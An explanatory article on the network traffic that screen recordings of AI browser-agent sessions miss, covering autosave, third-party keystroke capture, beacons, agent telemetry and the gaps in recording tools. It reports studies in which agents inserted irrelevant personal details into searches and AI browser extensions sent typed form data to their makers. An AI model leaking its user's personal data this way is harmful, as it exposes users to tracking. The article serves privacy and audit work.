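# Background network traffic that screen recordings of AI agent sessions do not show

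## What does a screen recording of an agent session show?

An AI agent that operates a web browser reads pages, clicks links and fills in forms on a person's behalf. Developers commonly document its sessions with a screen recording, which may be a set of screenshots, a video, or a replay of the pages the browser displayed. Meanwhile, the browser exchanges data with many servers, and much of this traffic never appears on screen. Pages save drafts while someone types, send click and scroll data to analytics companies, and load content that nobody has opened yet. The browser and the agent's software also send their own data.

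A screen recording may show an unsent form even though the data typed into it has already left the browser. For example, an agent signing its user up for a newsletter might type the user's email address, notice a condition the user would not accept, and stop before submitting the form. Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Every Keystroke You Make*, using an automated browser that filled in forms on about 15,000 websites without submitting any. On 1.09 percent of the sites, scripts belonging to other companies sent the typed email address to those companies' servers. The automated browser followed a fixed routine without an AI model, but page code that listens for keystrokes runs the same way whether a person, a script or an AI agent is typing.

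### The screenshot loop

A computer-use agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions. The model has no direct connection to the browser. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how the two work together. The program sends the model a task, and the model replies with an action, such as left-clicking at certain pixel coordinates, typing text, or taking a screenshot. The program performs the action in an isolated container or virtual machine and returns the result, which for a screenshot is an image. The model then chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google describe the same loop for their own models.

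No step of this loop gives the model information about network traffic. The model receives screenshots and short text acknowledgements of clicks and keystrokes (Anthropic says "OK" is enough). Some agents also read the text of the page, but that doesn't show network traffic either. So when an agent reports that it did not submit a form, it may be right that it never clicked the button, but the page may still have sent the text somewhere. Unless the developer has given the agent a tool for reading network logs, it can't tell any better than a person watching the recording.

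Agent sessions also produce fewer screenshots than actions. Claude can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and the program runs them in order. Only the screenshot action produces an image. Anthropic warns developers who want a human to confirm important actions that such a batch can complete a multistep action within one turn. OpenAI now recommends a method for its GPT-6 Astra model that can further lengthen the time between screenshots. The model writes code to operate the browser, and a single piece of code can combine actions, loops and conditions.

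### Stills, video and page replay

The simplest recording keeps the screenshots. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, shows a session as a series of screenshots, with the type, coordinates and time of each action and a list of the websites and applications the agent used. Cua's software, which lets agents control virtual computers, takes a screenshot after each click, key press or piece of typing. According to Cua's *Tracing API*, the resulting file also contains "API calls", which here means the agent program's commands to the virtual mouse and keyboard, not the browser's messages to websites.

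Video shows some of what happened between the stills, though often less than a viewer would assume. Browserbase, which rents cloud browsers to agent developers, assembles its videos from images captured through the DevTools Protocol, the interface programs use to control Chromium browsers. It captures a new image only when the visible page meaningfully changes, so if nothing changes for ten seconds, the company says, "we capture nothing". The browser may have been busy throughout a stretch without new images. Browserbase does record up to ten tabs as separate streams, so a viewer can check what a background tab displayed.

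A page replay looks like video, but a player rebuilds the page from a log instead of showing recorded pictures. The log contains changes to the page's structure (the DOM, the browser's internal tree of headings, fields, buttons and so on) along with mouse and keyboard events. Cloudflare (2026) announced this feature for its hosted browsers in April. It uses an open-source library called rrweb, as does OpenHands' *Browser Session Recording*.

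According to Cloudflare's *Session recording*, the rebuilt page leaves out drawings on canvas elements and everything inside frames from other sites, and by default it masks the content of every input field. Advertisements, payment fields and chat widgets often sit in such frames, so a replay can lack the parts of a page that other companies supply. In the newsletter case, the masking would keep a reviewer of the replay from seeing the address that the agent typed, even though another company's script on the live page could have read all of it.

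Browserbase also used rrweb, but its *Session Recordings* (2026) announced a switch to screen capture in January 2026. Browserbase said rrweb replays could look right but be wrong. A session replayed days later might show the weather or time on the day of the replay instead of what was on the agent's screen. Browserbase was promoting its replacement, but Cloudflare, which still sells rrweb replays, acknowledges the same weaknesses with frames and canvas elements.

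### Requests, and why they leave no trace on the screen

Browsers communicate with servers by sending requests. Each request is a message with an address, a method, some headers and sometimes a body. The two most common methods are GET, which retrieves data from the server, and POST, which sends data to it. Headers are labelled lines of additional information, such as the type of browser, the cookies that identify a returning visitor, or the address of the page that prompted the request. The data a request carries is its payload.

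GET requests usually fetch data and POST requests usually send it, but a GET request can also send data in its URL. For example, a request for an invisible one-pixel image can have an email address attached to the end of the image's URL. When the browser fetches the image, the server's operator receives the email address. Munir and colleagues therefore searched both the URLs and the bodies of requests for the text their browser had typed.

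The site the agent is visiting is the first party. A third party is any other company whose code or server takes part in the page, such as an advertising network or an analytics service. Third parties mostly take part through scripts, which are JavaScript programs that the browser downloads with the page and runs. A third party's script that the site includes directly in its page can read the page much as the site's own code can, including what someone types into a form.

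Scripts detect an agent's actions through event listeners, which make the browser run a certain function whenever a certain event occurs. Munir and colleagues found an average of 48.8 listeners per website, and third-party scripts had installed 81.3 percent of them. About 78 percent of sites had a listener for scrolling, 55 percent for clicks and 52 percent for key presses. Most of this is harmless, and a listener sends no data on its own, but nearly everything an agent does on a page can trigger code.

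The path from a keystroke to a server is short:

1. The agent's program types a letter into a field.
2. The browser notifies the listener and runs its function.
3. The function reads the key, or the whole content of the field.
4. It passes the text to one of the browser's built-in commands for making requests.
5. The request leaves.

When an agent types a letter into a form field, the letter appears on screen whether or not a script also sends it to a server. A script changes the picture only when it alters the page's elements, and it can send data without altering them. A menu can also open, or a panel can slide into view, without any network request, using code and text that the browser downloaded minutes earlier. Whether the picture changes is therefore poor evidence of whether the browser sent anything.

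Scripts from many third-party domains can load after an agent accepts a consent banner, but a recording would show only the banner disappearing. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks of an agent that they had told to dismiss anything obstructing the page. Across 445 sites, it explicitly accepted consent 201 times and rejected it once. On the 69 sites where they could compare consent clicks with ordinary clicks that loaded a page, scripts arrived from a mean of 9.2 new third-party domains in the ten seconds after a confirmed consent click, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click.

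Part of that difference came with a visible change, since the largest increases occurred when the page reloaded or moved on after the click. When the page stayed the same, the mean was 1.7 new domains, compared with 0.1 for ordinary clicks. The 1.7 figure is the better measure of what a viewer would miss, but it comes from only 31 clicks. The experiment also used one small open model from a single location in the United States, and it counted the domains that scripts came from, not the data they then sent.

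Almost all web traffic is now encrypted with TLS between the browser and the server. Someone observing the network from outside can usually tell which server the browser contacted and roughly how much data passed, but not what the data was. A record of the missing payloads has to come from the browser, the server, or a program that can decrypt the traffic on the way.

### Cuts and automatic stops

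Some recording products discard the stretches in which background traffic is likely to be the only activity. Warp, which makes software for coding agents, has its agents record themselves testing an application. According to Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings*, the company edits the recording before anyone sees it, cutting the gaps in which the agent is planning, waiting on a network call or idle, and keeping the stretches with interaction at normal speed. Two consecutive clicks in the video may have been a minute apart in the session, which is long enough for a page to save a draft or send several reports. An overlay marks the agent's keystrokes, but for ordinary text it shows only "typing…" to avoid leaking sensitive input.

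The edit suits Warp's purpose, which is to show a reviewer that a button now works. The omissions matter more for Upstash, which recommends its recordings for audit trails, among other uses. An Upstash recording stops after three minutes without on-screen activity, and after ten minutes regardless. Agents are sometimes inactive for that long while they wait for a slow report to finish or for a person to approve a purchase, and a single "wait" command in Anthropic's toolset can last five minutes. The page stays open and its scripts keep running, so the recording misses anything they send after the cutoff. Even before the cutoff, the video shows only the foreground tab, so it omits any page the agent has left open in another tab.

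Length limits can also cause a recording to miss part of a session. Warp ends a recording at ten minutes or one gibibyte, and discards it if the user cancels the conversation during recording. Cloudflare allows up to two hours. Recordings can also start late. According to Browserbase's *Session recording (rrweb)*, its page replay starts when the first page loads, not when the browser launches, so it leaves out anything the browser sends at startup. However, Browserbase says users can review network requests when they replay a session, and Cloudflare offers a separate log of requests alongside the replay.

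### Who sends the unseen traffic

The requests missing from a recording can come from four senders: the site, a third party's script, the browser, and the agent's software. Different people control these senders, and an agent's responsibility for a request depends on which one sent it.

A site's code sends data to the site's own servers, for example when a mail service stores a half-written message. A third party's script runs in the same page but sends data to its own company, as in the newsletter case. In both cases, the agent's typing may have triggered the request, although the agent gave no command to send anything. The browser also checks for updates and downloads lists of dangerous sites, whether or not any page requests them or anyone is using the computer.

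The agent's software is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the screenshot loop is itself network traffic whenever the model runs on a provider's servers. OpenAI tells developers plainly that its software kit sends page text or screenshots to the company. If the newsletter agent takes a screenshot after typing the email address, that image goes to the model's provider even if the page contains no tracking code whatever. (The provider probably had the address already, from the user's instructions. It may not have had the account balance or the medical appointment elsewhere on the screen.)

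Agent software may also send telemetry, or reports on its own use. According to the Browser Use project, reports from its widely used open-source library for browser agents may include task instructions, the addresses of visited pages, traces of the agent's actions and final results. The library sends them through PostHog, an analytics service, unless the developer switches them off. Cua's *Telemetry* describes a more limited default, which sends run durations, step counts and similar statistics but includes the conversation and the agent's actions only if the developer opts in. Recordings of two agents doing the same task on the same page could therefore look identical even if the agents sent very different data to their makers.

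*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) examined the network traffic of ten popular AI assistants that people install as browser extensions. The assistants sent page content, often the full structure of the page, to their own servers, and some contacted those servers without any explicit action by the user. One assistant, Merlin, also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on a United States tax website. The study dates from March 2025, and the products may have changed since.

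Which log can contain the software's requests depends on where the software runs. An extension runs inside the browser, so a log of the browser's traffic can include its requests. A library such as Browser Use controls the browser from a separate program and sends its telemetry from there, so even a complete log of the browser's traffic would not include it.

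## What does autosave send while the agent is still typing?

With autosave, a site's own code sends what someone has entered to the site's server without waiting for a save or submit command. This is why a half-written document usually survives a browser crash. It also means the site may have the contents of a form the agent never submitted.

### From keystroke to stored draft

Autosave code listens for the input event that follows each change to a field. To avoid a wasteful request at every keystroke, it often waits for a pause in typing, a technique called debouncing. Each event cancels any running timer and starts a new one, and the script acts only when a timer runs out. In an example from *Performance and DevTools*, a programming tutorial, a search box has a delay of 250 milliseconds, so quickly typing "javascript" triggers one search instead of ten. TanStack, which publishes JavaScript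 libraries, calls debouncing "intentionally lossy" because the script never acts on the values in between. According to Deno's *Debounce a function*, a program can also cancel a waiting call or run it early.

Wagtail, an open-source system for managing website content, turned autosave on by default in version 7.3, released in February 2026 (Wagtail, 2026). When the timer runs out, the script gathers the form's data, adds the number of the stored revision to overwrite, and sends everything to the server. According to Wagtail's developer documentation, the script runs only one save at a time. If the form changes several times during a save, the script sends one more request afterwards, with the latest data.

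The server's reply can change the page. When an agent starts a new page in Wagtail, the first successful save turns the creation form into an editing form, because the page now exists on the server. The reply can also report an error, such as an invalid entry, and Wagtail then pauses autosave. The server has still received the data, even if it doesn't store it.

Autosave can leave a trace on the screen. Wagtail's editor has an indicator for saved and paused drafts, and Google Docs displays "all changes saved", as Dunnette noted in *Version control to Major Tom* (2018). A reviewer who sees such a label knows that a save took place, but not what the request contained or how many came before it.

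Some autosave systems send the whole draft each time, and others send only the changes. WordPress, widely used software for running websites, sends the whole draft. *Post revisions*, a guide from the hosting service WordPress VIP, describes a background POST request with the current content. WordPress has also developed a feature that lets several people edit at once, with the browser sending updates to the document in batches. WordPress' *Building a custom sync provider for real-time collaboration* (2026) gives a default interval of four seconds for someone editing alone and one second when others are present. WordPress did not enable the feature in version 7.1. In a network log, a batch of changes could contain both a mistake and its correction, while a whole draft contains only the text present when it was sent.

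### What starts a save

A debounced autosave sends the draft once typing has paused for a set time. In the screenshot loop, the agent stops typing while the model chooses its next action. If that pause outlasts the site's timer, the site saves the draft, including any mistake the model is about to correct. A person who notices a typing error mid-word often fixes it before the timer runs out.

Agent software also doesn't always press keys one at a time. One of OpenAI's example programs enters a name with the "fill" command of Playwright, a browser automation library. The command inserts the complete text and triggers a single input event, so even a script that reacts to every event without a timer would receive only the finished text.

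Some sites save on a fixed schedule instead. WordPress' *Editor* documentation describes a monitor that checks for changes every 60 seconds by default and saves if it finds any, whether or not the writer has paused. The current editor first used ten seconds, as the developer aduth noted in *Block Editor*, until WordPress 5.1 restored the older default. Site owners can change the interval, and WordPress VIP suggests a longer one for sites where many editors work at once. *Autosave Form*, an add-on for the content system Drupal, also saves every 60 seconds unless the site's administrator changes the interval.

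A save can also follow a particular action. Browsers fire an event when the cursor leaves a field whose content has changed, so an agent that presses Tab may trigger a save of the field it just filled in. Other code saves when the user leaves the page, to catch text that a timer hasn't yet sent. *Changeset 55154* (2023), by the developer adamsilverstein, notes that the preview button in WordPress uses the autosave feature. If an agent previews a post before asking for permission to save it, the preview may already have saved the post.

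### Drafts that stay in the browser

A page can also save a draft on the computer where the browser runs, which sends nothing over the network. The places it can store data include localStorage, which survives when the browser closes, sessionStorage, which lasts as long as the tab, and IndexedDB, a database for larger amounts. According to Tiny's *Autosave plugin*, the plugin for TinyMCE, a text editor that many sites build into their pages, saves snapshots of the content to local storage at an interval.

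The WordPress editor autosaves to the server and also keeps a local copy in sessionStorage. WordPress' *Changeset 53090 for trunk/src/wp-includes/block-editor.php* (2022) set the interval for the local copy to 15 seconds. During a minute of writing, the editor may therefore store the text locally several times and send it once. It deletes the local copy after a successful save.

A recording can't reliably show whether a draft was saved locally or on the server. When an agent reopens a page, its earlier text may reappear, or a notice may offer to restore it. WordPress displays such notices for both kinds of draft. If the operator deletes the agent's container after the session, a local draft stored there is deleted too, while a server draft remains in the user's account. Some sites also hold a draft locally while the connection is down and send it later. A network log shows whether the text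 left the browser during the period the log covers.

### An amount typed as 1500 and corrected to 150

A recording and a server can end up with different values. In a hypothetical example, an agent fills in the amount on an expense claim. The site saves the draft after two seconds without typing, and a recorder takes a screenshot every five seconds.

| Time | Event | Field contains | Server receives |
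|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | Screenshot | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5.2 to 5.8 s | Agent types 1, 5, 0, 0 | 1500 by the end | Nothing, because each key restarts the timer |
| 7.8 s | Timer runs out | 1500 | 1500 |
| 8.5 s | Agent deletes the last zero | 150 | Nothing |
| 10.0 s | Screenshot | 150 | Nothing |
| 10.5 s | Timer runs out | 150 | 150 |
| 15.0 s | Screenshot | 150 | Nothing |

The server received 1500 and then 150. The screenshots show an empty field and then 150, so a reviewer would conclude that the agent entered the right amount the first time. If the agent had deleted the zero at 7.0 seconds, the timer would have restarted and the server would have received only 150, at 9.0 seconds.

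A fixed 60-second schedule would probably have missed the error too. The field contained 1500 for 2.7 seconds, so a check at a random moment in the minute would have had a 4.5 percent chance (2.7 / 60) of catching it. Debouncing sends fewer requests than a script that reacts to every key, but it is more likely than a fixed schedule to send this kind of mistake, because an agent that stops to check its work creates the pause that triggers a request.

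The example assumes that the recorder runs on its own schedule. If the recording were instead made from the agent's own screenshots, and the agent noticed the extra zero in one of them, the recording would include 1500. It could still miss the number if the agent's code read the field directly and corrected it without taking a screenshot.

### What the server keeps

WordPress keeps at most one autosave per user for each post, and each new autosave overwrites the last. If the server receives 1500 in a draft's autosave, that value would normally last only until the next autosave. WordPress keeps all ordinary revisions, which come from deliberate saves and updates, unless the site owner sets a limit.

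WordPress's help page also says that autosaves do not overwrite the actual post. This is true of published posts, so visitors don't see an agent's unfinished edits. But according to WordPress's *WP_REST_Autosaves_Controller::create_item*, an autosave updates a draft itself and creates no revision when the draft's author is editing it and nobody else has it open. The same applies when an agent works in the author's account. If the user asks the agent to try a new opening paragraph without saving, the new paragraph can replace the old one on the server within a minute, and the old text survives only if an earlier deliberate save stored it in a revision.

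Google Docs keeps more, including a version history that lists earlier states of a document. Each entry has a time stamp and the names of the people who were using the file, according to OpenStax's textbook chapter *versions and version history*. An error that an agent corrected can therefore remain in the history after the document looks right. It may also disappear, because Google occasionally merges revisions, as its *Find what's changed in a file* notes. A user can prevent a version from being merged by naming it, with a limit of 40 named versions per document and 15 per spreadsheet.

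### "Do not submit" and "do not store"

A user who tells an agent to fill in a form but not submit it may want to check the entries first, or may not want the site's owner to receive them yet. On a page with autosave, the agent can follow the instruction exactly and leave the form open for checking, but the site already has the data. An employer, insurer or shop that runs the site could in principle read the draft.

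OpenAI tells developers that typing sensitive information into a form counts as transmitting it, so the agent should ask for confirmation before typing, unless the user has already approved that specific use. The rule covers only sensitive data, such as contact details, medical and financial information, and passwords. OpenAI's booking demo, which uses a fictional reservation, fills in the fields first and asks for approval before submission. On a live site with autosave, the details could reach the server before the user is asked. Autosave could also send data during tests that let an agent work on a live site and block only its final request.

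Drafts can also reach colleagues. In a shared Google Doc, other people with the file open see text appear as someone types it, and anyone with permission to edit can view the version history later. Software flaws can also expose drafts. Wagtail (2026) disclosed one in May that let users who couldn't edit a page view its revisions if they knew the ID numbers of two of them. The flaw could expose only drafts that had left the browser.

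Autosave is worth leaving on. If an agent crashes, loses its connection or reaches a time limit, the user or another agent can continue from the last draft saved on the server. Autosave also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's operator. If a recording begins late or skips the moment of an edit, the site's history may still show what changed and when. In Google Sheets, for example, a user can right-click a cell and see its edit history, which might show that the cell contained 1500 before it was changed to 150.

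That evidence has limits. The history lists edits by account, so if the agent works in its user's account, both the agent's and the user's edits appear under the user's name. Owners of personal Google accounts can permanently delete a file's history. In Sheets, a cell's history may leave out changes made by formulas, formatting changes, and added or deleted rows and columns. Restoring an earlier version of a spreadsheet also clears the cell-by-cell history from before the restore, so a user who undoes an agent's mistake this way erases part of the record of that mistake. Google advises anyone who needs that history to make a copy of the spreadsheet instead.

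## Who else receives text that was typed but never submitted?

Advertising, analytics and session-replay companies can receive text typed into a form but never submitted, if their scripts run on the same page as the form. Even the site's owner may not know about this form-abandonment capture. Senol, Acar and colleagues (*Leaky Forms*, 2022) wrote to 58 sites where they had found it. Trello, FiveThirtyEight and several others replied that they had been unaware of the collection and had removed it.

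### How scripts read a form

A script can attach an event listener to one field or to the whole page. The browser reports each key press in a field to the elements that contain it as well, so a single listener at the top of the page can pick up typing in every form. Munir and colleagues saw both. The search box that Google supplies to other sites listens only to its own field. Yandex Metrica, an analytics service, listens for key presses anywhere on the page but sends only the text in form fields.

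A script can assemble the text letter by letter from key events, which identify each key pressed. It can also read the field's current value, for example when the cursor leaves the field or when the agent clicks something. Senol and colleagues found that Facebook's advertising script sent a coded version of the email address on 17 sites, although their browser had not clicked a submit button. They believe the script mistook clicks on unrelated buttons for submissions. An agent that fills in an address and then clicks elsewhere on the page could trigger the same transmission.

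Some scripts send the address once it is complete. Others, including those of Yandex and the session-replay service FullStory, send it character by character, so the companies also receive mistakes that the agent corrects straight away. A debounced autosave would miss these mistakes.

The company that receives the text may not be the one whose script read it. In visits from the EU, Senol and colleagues found 1,844 sites where email addresses went to trackers. On 565 of them, no script from the receiving domain had helped start the request. For example, a script from CafeMedia, which sells advertising for publishers, sent coded addresses to Yahoo. A list of the companies whose scripts a page loads can therefore leave out some that receive the text.

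### What the companies do with it

Shops and their marketing suppliers email people who type an address but leave before buying or signing up. In the six weeks after their desktop crawls, Senol and colleagues received 290 emails from 88 sites where they had typed an address without submitting it. Most offered a discount or invited the recipient back. Such an email may be the only sign an agent's user sees that the address left the page.

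Other companies use email addresses for identity matching, or recognising the same person across sites and devices. People keep an address for years and give it to many businesses, so it can identify them even when their browser blocks tracking cookies. The script usually converts the address into a hash, a code that is always the same for a given address. Two companies can then compare hashes without exchanging the address itself. TowerData, a marketing-data company, collected hashes of addresses typed into login forms on WebMD and Fox News. If an agent types the user's real address on a medical site, a matching company could connect the visit to the user, even if the operator starts every session in a fresh cloud browser with no cookies.

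Session-replay services record visitors' clicks, scrolling and typing so that a site's owner can watch the visit later. They work much like the page replays that developers make of their own agents. If an agent visits a site that uses such a service, the site's owner may have a recording that shows text missing from the developer's replay.

Some companies collect unsubmitted text for purposes other than marketing. Google's search box sends text as the user types to fetch suggestions, and the hotel company Marriott told Senol and colleagues that it used a replay service for customer care, technical support and fraud prevention. ActiveProspect, whose product certifies that people agreed to be contacted, said it marks data from abandoned forms for deletion within 72 hours.

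### Why masking fails

Scripts can read the value of a password field even when the screen shows only dots. Replay services therefore add their own filters, which often skip any field whose type is "password". A "show password" button defeats this kind of filter by changing the field's type to ordinary text. An agent that works from screenshots has some reason to click that button, since it can't otherwise check what it typed.

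Filters can also fail when nobody touches the button. Senol and colleagues first imitated the button by changing the field type, then revisited the affected sites without changing it. Passwords still reached trackers on 52 sites. Yandex Metrica collected them on 50 of those sites, even though its code contained a filter for password fields. Almost all of the 50 sites used React, a popular library for building web pages. The researchers considered the collection accidental and reported it to Yandex, which then released a fix.

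Text in ordinary fields is harder to filter because nothing in a comment box's code indicates that the text typed there is a diagnosis. FullStory's documentation describes attempts to exclude sensitive information, but Munir and colleagues found that its script sent email addresses and phone numbers.

### Listening and sending

Munir and colleagues measured how often scripts listen for keystrokes and how often the typed text is then sent from the browser. They drew 3,000 sites from each of five popularity bands within the top million. They chose up to ten subpages per site, preferring those with forms, for a total of 125,355 pages and 312,741 forms. Before any page code ran, they replaced the browser's commands for adding listeners with versions that also logged each use. Their automated browser then moved the mouse, pressed navigation keys, filled in the forms and typed outside any field,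 but submitted nothing. They searched the browser's requests for the text it had entered.

Third-party scripts listened for keystrokes on 38.52 percent of the sites. (Another passage of the study gives 41.57 percent without explaining the difference.) On at least 3.18 percent of sites, the company behind one of these scripts also received the text typed in the browser. Companies received text from general form fields on 2.09 percent of sites, email addresses on 1.09 percent, phone numbers on 0.15 percent, and passwords on 0.01 percent, which is one or two sites in the sample.

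So only about one in twelve sites with a third-party keystroke listener had one that was observed sending typed text. Listeners have many other uses. Vimeo's video player listened for keys on 3 percent of sites, presumably so viewers could control the video from the keyboard, and sent typed text on 0.01 percent. Cloudflare's analytics script listened on 8.49 percent and sent text on 0.10 percent.

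Whether a tracker collects typed text can depend as much on the site's settings as on the tracker's script. *Tracker Installations Are Not Created Equal* (2025) checked separately whether a site had installed Meta's or Google's tracking code and whether the site had configured it to collect form data. Its crawler inserted a form into each page and submitted it, so the study did not measure how often trackers collect text from abandoned forms. For abandoned forms too, finding a known tracker on the page does not establish that the tracker collected the text.

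The 3.18 percent figure is a lower bound because it counts only scripts that used one of three keyboard events and sent text the researchers could recognise, whether plain, hashed or encoded. In the same crawl, third parties on 2,112 sites, or 14.5 percent, collected form input without keystroke listeners, mostly by reading the fields directly. This suggests how much the 3.18 percent figure leaves out. Some of this collection was also for search suggestions, but the 14.5 percent figure is more useful for judging whether an agent's text left the page.

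Munir and colleagues typed a different email address on each site, which let them trace the unsolicited email they later received back to 50 sites. On only three of those sites had they seen the company behind a keystroke listener receive typed text. The addresses left the other 47 sites by routes the researchers did not identify.

### The earlier measurement

Senol and colleagues visited the 100,000 most popular sites in May and June 2021, from servers in Frankfurt and New York. Their browser searched each home page for an email or password field and, if it found none, followed up to ten links. It typed with randomly varied pauses and pressed Tab after each field. Trackers received email addresses before submission on 1,844 sites when visited from the EU and 2,950 when visited from the United States.

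Nearly all sites on the EU list were also on the American one. The difference came largely from companies that avoided collecting from European visitors. TowerData's server, for example, returned an error code meaning "unavailable for legal reasons" to requests from the EU. An agent's text may therefore reach different companies depending on where its cloud browser runs, which may not be the user's country.

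The type of site made an even larger difference. Among sites where a browser in the United States filled in an email address, 15.1 percent of online shops passed it to a tracker, compared with 0.7 percent of government and military sites. Comparing shops is a common task for agents. If the 2021 rate still held and shops behaved independently of one another, an agent that typed its user's address at five shops would have a 56 percent chance of sending it to at least one tracker (1 − 0.849^5).

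The two studies' overall rates look similar, but they count different things.

| | Munir and colleagues | Senol and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 15,000 from the top million | Top 100,000 |
| Browser's location | California | Frankfurt and New York |
| Text counted | Anything typed into a form | Email addresses and passwords |
| How the script read it | Keystroke listeners only, for the 3.18 percent | Any method |
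| Recipients counted | Any third party | Third parties identified as trackers |
| Sites where email addresses left | 1.09 percent | 1.9 percent (EU), 3.0 percent (US) |

The two studies used different methods, so the last row is not evidence of a decline since 2021. The later study left out every script that took an address without a keystroke listener, and it included far more little-known sites. The earlier one left out third parties that it could not identify as trackers. Without that restriction, its American count rises from 2,950 sites to 3,790. The percentage also depends on the denominator, since the 2,950 sites are 3.0 percent of those that loaded but 5.6 percent of those where the browser found an email field to fill.

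### What carries over to AI agents

No known study has measured the capture of text that real AI agents type into forms but never submit. The closest work, a comparison by Sakib and colleagues, recorded the trackers that agents encountered but did not test whether anyone captured the text the agents typed. The two form studies used scripted browsers, so applying their rates to agents requires some inference.

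The same basic mechanism applies when an agent types key by key. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright. The browser marked the resulting events as trusted, the label it gives to real input but not to events generated by a page's script.

Agents don't always type one key at a time. When an agent uses Playwright's "fill" command, a script that builds text from keystrokes gets nothing, but a script that reads the field's value still gets all of it. Pasting produces key events for the shortcut but not for each letter, and scripts can still read the value. If the agent's code sets the value directly through JavaScript, the browser may fire no event at all, but a script that checks the fields on a timer or at the next click can still find the text. The 3.18 percent rate is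 therefore a rather poor fit for an agent that fills fields in one step, and the 14.5 percent rate for scripts that read fields directly is a better one.

Sites may also recognise an agent and treat it differently. Choudhary and colleagues could identify every agent session from the rate of mouse events and the share of clicks with no mouse movement before them. Their human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs rather than doing the agents' tasks, which may have made humans and agents easier to tell apart. A site that recognises an agent may not block it. Sakib and colleagues found that sites refused an ordinary Playwright-controlled browser on 0.2 percent of home pages but on 10.4 percent of the next five pages it opened. Refusals did not rise in this way for their two agents. Modifying the ordinary browser to avoid most refusals did not increase the number of trackers it recorded, so blocking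 probably explains little of the difference between agents and scripted browsers.

Consent choices probably explain more. The main figures in both form studies come from browsers that ignored consent banners, whereas the agent that Sakib and colleagues logged usually accepted them. At the same web addresses, their agents recorded 1.5 to 1.7 times as many tracking companies as a scripted browser, and the additional companies included session-replay services. Senol and colleagues tested how consent affects email capture on 7,720 sites with banners. In the tests from the United States, email addresses reached trackers on 242 sites when the browser accepted everything, 228 when it ignored the banner and 199 when it rejected everything. An agent that accepts banners may expose its user's text to somewhat more companies, but rejecting them does not prevent most of the capture.

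Agents also leave forms open for longer than people do. In the logged crawl by Sakib and colleagues, the median step took 12.8 seconds, much of it spent waiting for the model. These waits give a script that collects form text at intervals more chances to run than it would have while a person types and moves on.

The text agents type may be more revealing than the test data in either study. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay, along with emails or chat messages that mixed relevant and irrelevant personal details. Some agents put the irrelevant details into their searches. In the paper's illustration, an agent looking for glucose test strips adds that the buyer is recently divorced. The study evaluated the agents' actions and did not track which companies received the text, but search boxes are among the fields that third parties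 most often read. Removing the irrelevant details before the task began raised the agents' success rate by up to 17.9 percent.

An operator can prevent much of the capture by blocking requests to known trackers. Munir and colleagues caught companies' scripts sending keystrokes, and 84.6 percent of those scripts belonged to trackers on public blocklists. The built-in protections in Safari and Firefox did not stop the transmission on any of the ten sites where Senol and colleagues tested them, because those browsers mainly restrict cookies and let the requests through. The uBlock Origin extension and the Brave browser do block the requests.

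### Is it wiretapping?

Munir and colleagues call a script a wiretapper if it captures keystrokes and its company receives them. They use the word as a description and do not claim that 3.18 percent of sites broke the law. They cite the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which was written for telephones in 1967 and requires the consent of everyone taking part in a communication. For consent to be valid, the user would have to give it before the capture, knowing that a third party might receive the keystrokes. The researchers did not examine consent banners or privacy policies, so their results don't show how many sites had such consent.

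Courts had not settled the matter by the time of the study. In 2024, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that tracking page views was not interception under that state's law. In 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had violated the California law by receiving health information from the Flo app. Senol and colleagues argue that in the EU, collecting unsubmitted addresses for advertising or tracking generally requires prior consent, while collecting them for a security check might not. Neither study considers whether an agent's click on "accept" counts as its user's consent. Sakib and colleagues recommend that agent software let users choose whether to accept tracking, so that the agent does not accept it just to dismiss a banner.

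## What do pages report about a visit, during it and after it ends?

Many pages report what a visitor does, including how far they scroll, what they click and when they leave. Pages usually send these reports as beacons, small messages to a server whose response the page doesn't use. A page often sends its last beacon as it closes, when the recording may already have stopped. Some sites can send data even later, through a script that the browser runs when none of the site's pages are open.

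### Four ways to send a report

One long-established way for a page to report activity is the tracking pixel, an invisible image whose URL contains the data being sent. If the browser requests `/pixel.gif?page=pricing&event=scroll&depth=75`, the server's operator learns that someone scrolled three quarters of the way down the pricing page.

A script can also send the report in the body of an ordinary request, but the browser normally cancels unfinished requests when the page closes or the agent follows a link. To avoid losing the last reports, some developers used synchronous requests, which froze the page until the server answered.

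The sendBeacon command avoids that delay. According to W3C, a web standards body, the browser queues the report and sends it as a POST request while the page carries on. The command returns "true" once the browser has queued the report, even if the report never reaches the server. The fourth method is fetch, the general command for making requests, with its keepalive option, which lets a request continue after its page has gone. sendBeacon requests have this option switched on automatically.

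Under WHATWG's standard for browser requests, the browser stops every unfinished request when a page ends, except those marked keepalive. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, handles keepalive requests in the main browser process instead of the process that runs the page. Closing a tab therefore doesn't interrupt them as long as the browser keeps running.

The standard limits the bodies of a page's unfinished keepalive requests to 64 kibibytes in total. That is enough for about 11,000 English words (65,536 bytes at six bytes a word), so the limit rarely affects a click report or a half-filled form, but it could stop a site from saving a very long draft as the agent leaves. If a report would exceed the limit, sendBeacon returns "false" and sends nothing. Chung (2024) listed further limits in Chrome, including 256 pending keepalive requests per top-level frame (roughly,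 per tab) and 2,048 across the browser.

### What a report contains

W3C's example of a click report contains the event and the number of milliseconds since the page began loading. Analytics scripts commonly add the page's address, the screen size, and a number that identifies the visitor.

With sendBeacon, the browser also attaches any cookies it would normally send to the receiving server. If an agent works in its user's everyday browser, those cookies can link the agent's click to earlier visits, even when the report itself is nearly empty. A fresh browser profile has no old cookies to send, but it still sends the reports. W3C advises browser makers to keep sendBeacon working in private browsing, partly because a site could otherwise detect that mode.

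Agent actions set off reports through the events they cause in the page:

| Action | Event available to the page | What the page may send |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | scroll | Scroll depth, at once or in a later batch |
| Clicking | click | The item clicked and the time |
| Switching to another tab | visibilitychange | A summary of the visit so far |
| Following a link in the same tab | visibilitychange and pagehide | A summary of the visit |
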